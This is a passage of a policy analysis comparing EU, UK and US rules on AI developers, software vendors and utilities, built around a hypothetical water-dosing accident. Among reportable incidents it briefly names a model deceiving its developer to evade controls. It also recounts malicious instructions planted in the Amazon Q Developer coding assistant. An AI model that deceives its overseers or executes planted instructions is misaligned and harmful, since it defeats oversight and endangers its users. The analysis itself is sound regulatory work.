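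A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). They also include theft of or tampering with model weights that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*).

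According to the statute text on Counsel Stack, the office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the list doesn't include utilities or vendors. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year, which will probably be too late and too vague for a waterworks to learn from it that its assistant depends on a faulty model.

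### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. The final law copies most of California's approach, including its two groups of developers and its idea of catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish and follow a risk framework and file disclosures with the state, according to Davis Polk (2026).

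New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The reports go to the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The department can also write and enforce rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so it can add detail without waiting for the legislature. The Trump administration wants one federal law instead of separate state ones, so both state laws could be short-lived.

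New York's utilities report their AI to the Public Service Commission, and model developers will report to a different state body. Neither body requires reports from the software vendors between developers and utilities.

### The dosing accident under each law

Suppose the vendor starts selling the advisor in January 2028 and the accident happens that March. All these laws will apply by then unless lawmakers change them first.

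| Law and company | Before the accident | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: developer of an open-source model without systemic risk | Copyright policy and training summary; a written agreement if the advisor is high-risk | Nothing specific, beyond any help the agreement promises |
| AI Act: developer of a model with systemic risk | The same, plus documents for vendors, risk tests and security | Reports to the AI Office if it learns that its model was involved in a serious incident |
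| AI Act: vendor, if the advisor is high-risk | The seven duties above and a written agreement with the developer | Investigates, corrects the product and reports within 15 days, or 10 if someone died |
| AI Act: vendor, if it is not | Supports its staff's understanding of AI; tells users they are dealing with AI unless that is obvious | Nothing |
| AI Act: utility, if the advisor is high-risk | Follows the instructions, assigns a trained overseer and keeps logs for at least six months | Informs the vendor and the authority at once |
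| SB 53 and RAISE Act: developer, if its model is a frontier model | Publishes a report on the model; large developers also publish a framework | Nothing |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: vendor and utility | Nothing | Nothing |

In the EU, the vendor's duties depend mostly on whether the advisor is high-risk under the AI Act. If it is, the operator's decision to follow the advice does not excuse the vendor from reporting, because the Act covers AI malfunctions that lead to serious harm "directly or indirectly". If it isn't, the Act does not require the vendor to test the advisor or report the injuries.

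In the United States, the result would be the same if 400 people were hurt, because the advisor did not commit a crime by itself, escape anyone's control or help anyone build a weapon. Drinking-water rules would require the utility to warn its customers, but they put no duty on the vendor. Texas might sue if the vendor had exaggerated the advisor's accuracy, as it sued Pieces Technologies over its claims.

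Injured customers could still seek compensation. A new EU directive treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for defects that injure people, even without proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. US courts can also hear negligence and product liability claims, though they differ on whether advisory software counts as a product. The threat of a lawsuit may make a vendor test more carefully, but it doesn't alert other waterworks to a defect.

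### What developers can be expected to test

Developers argue that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers may not know who has downloaded them. New York accepted part of this argument in the terms on which Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act. If an unaffiliated company modified the model involved in an incident, the developer reporting it may describe the limits of what it knows (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). Requiring developers to test every possible product would also favour the richest companies and might end the release of open models, which give a waterworks its best protection against losing access to a model.

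Anyone can run an open-weight model, so the usual claim that only the developer can test the base model is not literally true of these models. But only the developer can examine the training data, compare earlier versions and test a model before anyone depends on it. For a hosted model, only the developer can test each new version before customers get it.

Testing by the model developer also saves duplicated work, just as one vendor testing for all its utilities does. Ruling out an error rate above about 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 correct answers in a row, or 100 hours of checking, which a small vendor would probably not do.

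Developers are right that they cannot test a dosing advisor for plants they have never seen. The vendor has to do that, and the plant has to check its own concentrations and pumps. But developers can test skills that many products need, such as converting units, using the latest of two conflicting figures, and reporting that a number is missing. The advisor in the example failed to use the latest figure. Its vendor could have caught the error by testing what happens when the solution changes, and the developer could have told every vendor how often the base model uses an outdated figure.

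The AI Act comes close to this division of work where the vendor of a high-risk system has a written agreement with the model's developer. For other products built on an open-source model, the three laws do not require a developer that learns of such a weakness to tell the vendors, unless the model has systemic risk.

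## Direct oversight of suppliers: EU finance rules, the UK bill and US proposals

The EU's AI Act puts few duties on the vendor of a dosing advisor unless the product counts as high-risk. Banks in the EU get more help with their suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, financial regulators can supervise a technology company directly if enough banks, insurers and investment firms depend on it. The UK Parliament is close to passing a bill that would allow something similar for suppliers to energy, water and health services, while the United States has only proposals.

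### How the EU picks out critical suppliers

DORA treats any outside company that provides a financial firm with cloud computing, software, data analytics or network services as a technology supplier, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. A model developer that sells to a bank fits this description. For most suppliers the law works only through the customer, as the North American grid's rules do. Direct supervision begins when the EU's three financial authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designate a supplier as critical:

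1. Every financial firm keeps a register of its technology contracts. For its most important functions, the register also names the subcontractors behind the service.
2. The authorities collect the registers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes this as the starting point for the first designations.
3. They assess suppliers on four criteria: how far a failure would disrupt financial services, how important the dependent firms are, whether those firms use the supplier for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.
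4. They notify the supplier, which has six weeks to object.
5. They publish the list and make one of the three authorities the supplier's lead overseer.

The EU registers would be the most useful part for other sectors to copy. EU authorities receive them in a standard format from thousands of firms, so they can spot when firms share a supplier, which no single bank could do. New York's commission, by comparison, asked 12 utilities for an inventory.

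### Which companies are on the list

The authorities published their first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. It includes cloud companies, data centre operators, telecommunications providers and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them.

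The list includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all train general-purpose models, but they are probably on it because banks run so much of their business in those companies' clouds. It does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, whose main business is models.

The law does not exempt such companies. In 2025, few banks are likely to have relied on a language model for a critical function, and a bank could replace a model more easily than its entire cloud service. A company that only develops models would therefore have scored low on two of the four criteria. The authorities must update the list every year, and they could add a developer as banks come to depend on its models.

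### What a lead overseer can do

The lead overseer can demand documents, question staff and inspect offices and data centres. It can inspect a site outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the other country's authorities don't object. It looks at how the supplier manages security, service quality, testing and incidents, and can then recommend changes, including to the use of subcontractors.

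If a company withholds information or obstructs an investigation, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of $100 billion, the fine could reach $2.7 million a day and about $500 million in total. That is half a percent of annual turnover, compared with up to 3% for a model developer that breaks the AI Act.

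A supplier that rejects a recommendation does not face the fine. It has 60 days to say whether it will comply or explain why not, and the overseer can make an inadequate answer public. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. Because this sanction falls on the supplier's customers, a regulator would hesitate to use it against a cloud company that thousands of banks cannot quickly leave.

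DORA also requires banks' contracts to include some terms that utilities have to negotiate for themselves. When a service supports a critical function, the supplier must tell the bank about any development that could materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. The supplier would have to report a replacement model that gave worse answers only if the contract set a level of accuracy. The contract must also provide a transition period when the service ends. That would help if a vendor dropped a product, but not if a government ordered a model off the market in one evening, as happened in June 2026.

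Pendleton and colleagues point out that an AI failure at a bank might cause an unneeded fraud alert, while one at a utility might cut off power or water. This somewhat understates the risk in finance, where a failed payment system can also do great harm. But the EU has built its most detailed supervision of technology suppliers around banks, and utilities benefit only indirectly. If an overseer gets Amazon to improve the security of its data centres, a water company whose assistant runs there also benefits, but it has no right to see the overseer's findings.

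### The UK bill

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced by the government in November 2025, would extend 2018 rules that cover operators of essential services such as energy, drinking water, health and transport. The House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Most of the detail will come in later regulations, and ComplianceHub (2026) does not expect the new duties to have real effect until around 2028.

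The UK bill would regulate managed service providers directly, as the EU's NIS2 directive already does. techUK's *What are the key areas of focus* defines them as companies that work for another organisation under a contract, manage its IT on a continuing basis, and have a connection to its systems. A contractor that runs a water company's computers clearly qualifies. A vendor that sells an AI assistant may not, because keeping one product up to date may not count as managing the customer's IT.

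These providers, along with regulated digital services and data centres, would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. They would then have to identify and notify customers that the incident had probably harmed. Under US rules, a utility has to rely on its contract with the supplier for such notice. The duty to notify customers would not cover a planned change of model.

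### The power to designate a critical supplier

The bill also lets regulators designate individual companies as critical suppliers. The government's main example is Synnovis, which runs pathology tests for London hospitals. After a cyberattack on the company in June 2024, hospitals had to cancel or postpone more than 11,000 appointments and operations, and to appeal urgently for blood donors. The 2018 rules put no statutory duties on suppliers like Synnovis.

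UK government's *Designating critical suppliers* sets out conditions that a supplier must meet in full:

- It supplies goods or services directly to an essential operator, a regulated digital service or a managed service provider, and the same regulator oversees that customer.
- It relies on network and information systems to do so.
- An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the customer's service, or such services more widely.
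- The disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in some part of the UK.

The regulator must also consider whether customers could realistically buy the service elsewhere and whether other rules already deal with the risk. The company can appeal to a tribunal.

The table applies these tests to some hypothetical suppliers of a water company. The classifications are unofficial.

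| Supplier | Managed service provider? | Possible critical supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor that runs the company's computers remotely | Yes | Only if it is too small for the ordinary rules |
| Vendor of a dosing advisor installed at the plant, with no remote access | No, because it has no connection | Yes in principle, but hard to justify while the plant can run without the advisor |
| Vendor of the same advisor hosted in the cloud | Doubtful, though it may be a regulated digital service | The same, unless the digital service rules already cover it |
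| Developer that sells a model directly to the water company | No | Yes in principle, but an office chatbot would fail on impact |
| Developer that sells the model only to the vendor | No | Not by the water regulator |

The last row has an exception when the vendor is a digital service or managed service provider, which the Information Commission regulates. The developer then supplies a regulated company directly, so the Commission could designate the developer. The Commission would still have to find that losing the model would cause significant disruption, which is easier to show for a model used in hundreds of products than for one used in a single dosing advisor.

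How the bill applies to makers of pumps, controllers and SCADA software is clearer. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who took the bill through its Commons committee in February 2026, confirmed that regulators could designate vendors of operational technology, according to the transcript in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12* (2026). He also called the test for designation "a very high bar indeed" and expected regulators to designate very few companies.

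Two regulators can act together on one supplier. In the government's example, a company serves both water and energy operators from the same systems, and each regulator designates it after they share information. This could reveal a fault that many operators have in common, but only if the regulators know what each vendor's product is built on. The minister said the regulators would use supply-chain risk assessments that operators will have to share.

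Designated suppliers would have security duties, which ministers have not yet written. The tests for designation concern incidents that affect a supplier's systems, so they may not cover wrong advice from a model or a planned change of model. The US incident-reporting rules may have the same gap.

The government has since proposed broader powers. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reports that in August it raised the possibility of banning essential services from buying from risky vendors. In October the government tabled a clause on AI companies. Smith (2026), in a critical account, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect these companies and test their platforms, wherever they are based. If such a clause becomes law, the UK could examine a model developer without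 first showing that it supplies a hospital or a water company.

### The US framework of 2024

On 14 November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure. It recommended that cloud companies secure their machines and watch for suspicious activity, and that AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses. Operators were to protect their own systems, be open about their use of AI and report how it performed. The framework also covered public bodies and civil society, but had no separate role for the software vendor between developer and operator.

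The framework came out of the department's AI Safety and Security Board, whose members included chief executives of AI and infrastructure companies. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the board, and the department dismissed the board's members. The framework was always voluntary, and companies can still follow it.

### Making AI a critical sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, a label that water, energy and health already have. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) applies four tests that CISA has proposed for new sectors:

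| CISA's test | ARI's case for AI |
|---|---|
| The sector's assets serve common functions | Developers, data centres, chip makers and delivery platforms together produce and supply AI |
| Disruption would be debilitating | Defence, finance, energy and government increasingly rely on AI |
| Existing rules do not manage sector-wide risk | Federal frameworks did not anticipate poisoned training data or weaknesses that spread from one model |
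| Designation would improve coordination | No single company can defend against attacks that cross companies and sectors |

ARI's best example of a weakness spreading from a supplier is the July 2025 attack on Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. An attacker got malicious instructions into the official version, which had 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. Like Orion's customers, users would have received them from a supplier they trusted.

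Under the proposal, the government would choose a lead agency, define which companies belong to the sector and develop security standards for AI. ARI also asks Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security requirements, build capacity to share threat information and fund research.

The request to Congress matters more than the designation, because a designation alone would give an AI company contacts and information without giving anyone the power to inspect it. Water is already a designated sector with the EPA as its lead agency, yet water utilities still have no federal minimum standard for cybersecurity.

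The proposal may also miss software vendors between AI developers and infrastructure operators. ARI limits the sector to organisations whose primary purpose is developing, training, deploying or operating AI. A company that sells maintenance software with an added AI assistant has a different primary purpose, so it could fall outside unless the government defined the sector more broadly.

Other sectors have sought the label without success. In 2023, a successor to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to study cyber strategy, recommended designating space systems. Space still lacks the status, although other critical sectors depend on satellites. Choosing a lead agency for AI would also be difficult. ARI prefers CISA, but SC Media notes that Commerce and Treasury already have large roles in AI policy. The June 2026 withdrawal and the Pentagon's ban showed how differently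 two departments can treat the same developer.

### Carnegie's case for acting early

*Load-Bearing*, the Carnegie paper of 3 December 2026, makes recommendations to federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies. It takes the methods engineers and regulators have used to introduce other advanced technologies into critical systems and applies them to AI. Pendleton and colleagues believe governments and companies must act before AI is so deeply embedded that correcting a mistake is impractical or too expensive.

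They argue this partly because they expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer people who could step in or reverse a decision. To the objection that safety measures would slow the industry, they reply that the momentum behind AI investment is strong enough to absorb the extra cost. That is plausible for the largest developers, but less obviously true for a vendor with thirty employees and a few dozen utility customers.

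Pendleton and colleagues write that reflexive opposition to regulation in the United States stands in the way of more oversight, even though prominent AI developers have suggested it. Industry groups are asking for different measures. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, including stronger basic cybersecurity and the use of AI to defend industrial plants. The report focuses mainly on attackers who use AI.

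### What critics of direct oversight say

Direct supervision is efficient in theory. If 200 water companies each spent ten hours questioning the same vendor, they would use 2,000 hours and probably get the same prepared answers. One inspector with legal powers could spend 200 hours on that vendor and see records that none of the customers could.

But regulators need staff who know what to ask about AI. Most inspectors of water or hospitals have never assessed a language model, and AI companies pay far more than the civil service. A House of Lords committee warned in November 2026 that UK regulators need sufficient resources and capacity to enforce the new rules (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). DORA charges designated suppliers for the cost of their oversight and fills skills gaps partly by pooling staff from EU and national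 authorities. UK regulators could also borrow specialists from the country's AI Security Institute, which already tests leading models. Much of the useful work needs less expertise. For example, an inspector can check whether a vendor logs the model version behind each answer without understanding how the model works.

Ben Spencer, who spoke for the opposition in the Commons committee, thought the UK tests were too vague for a regulator to apply. He argued that almost every company that serves a hospital uses computers, and that a hospital needs its cleaners as much as its laboratory to keep working. He wanted thresholds for economic loss and the number of people affected. Narayan replied that a company must meet all the tests to be designated. Spencer's point has some force, because the government could not estimate in its own impact assessment how many small firms regulators would designate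 or what the duties would cost them.

That uncertainty could favour large companies. If compliance cost £200,000 a year, a vendor with revenue of £2 million would spend a tenth of it, while one with £200 million would spend a thousandth. Spencer feared that some companies would stop selling to essential services rather than risk designation, and a hospital would then have fewer vendors to choose from. The government has promised that duties on critical suppliers will be no stricter than those on the operators themselves. DORA avoids most of this problem by designating only very large companies, which can afford the cost.

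DORA's approach leaves out almost all technology suppliers. In 2023 the EU authorities counted about 15,000 technology companies that directly served financial firms, so the 19 on the list are roughly one in 800. A small vendor whose AI product is popular with rural banks will probably never have a lead overseer. The UK bill handles this better because its test is the effect of a failure, which even a very small firm can meet. But a vendor with 40 small customers might seriously harm each of them without any one failure being large enough to meet the test.

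Alison Griffiths, a Conservative MP, told the committee that industrial equipment often reaches a site through integrators and distributors, so its maker may not know where it ended up. She worried that one operator might report a flaw while others with identical equipment heard nothing. Operators using the same general-purpose model could also miss warnings about its flaws in this way.

EU oversight of named suppliers is only a year old, too recent to show whether it prevents failures. But within ten months of DORA taking effect, the authorities had gathered the registers, heard objections and listed the companies European finance depends on most. Regulators of water or electricity could do the same for the models inside vendors' products if they required operators to keep such a register and vendors to name the model in it.

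Operators may still become less careful once a regulator supervises their vendor. ARI cites a review of 74 studies, from fields including healthcare and aviation, as showing that human oversight weakens when an automated system supplies the answer. People may trust an officially supervised supplier in a similar way, though the studies did not test that. DORA is meant to prevent this by keeping each bank fully responsible for its own compliance. The UK bill leaves operators' duties in place, so each plant would still have to run its own tests.
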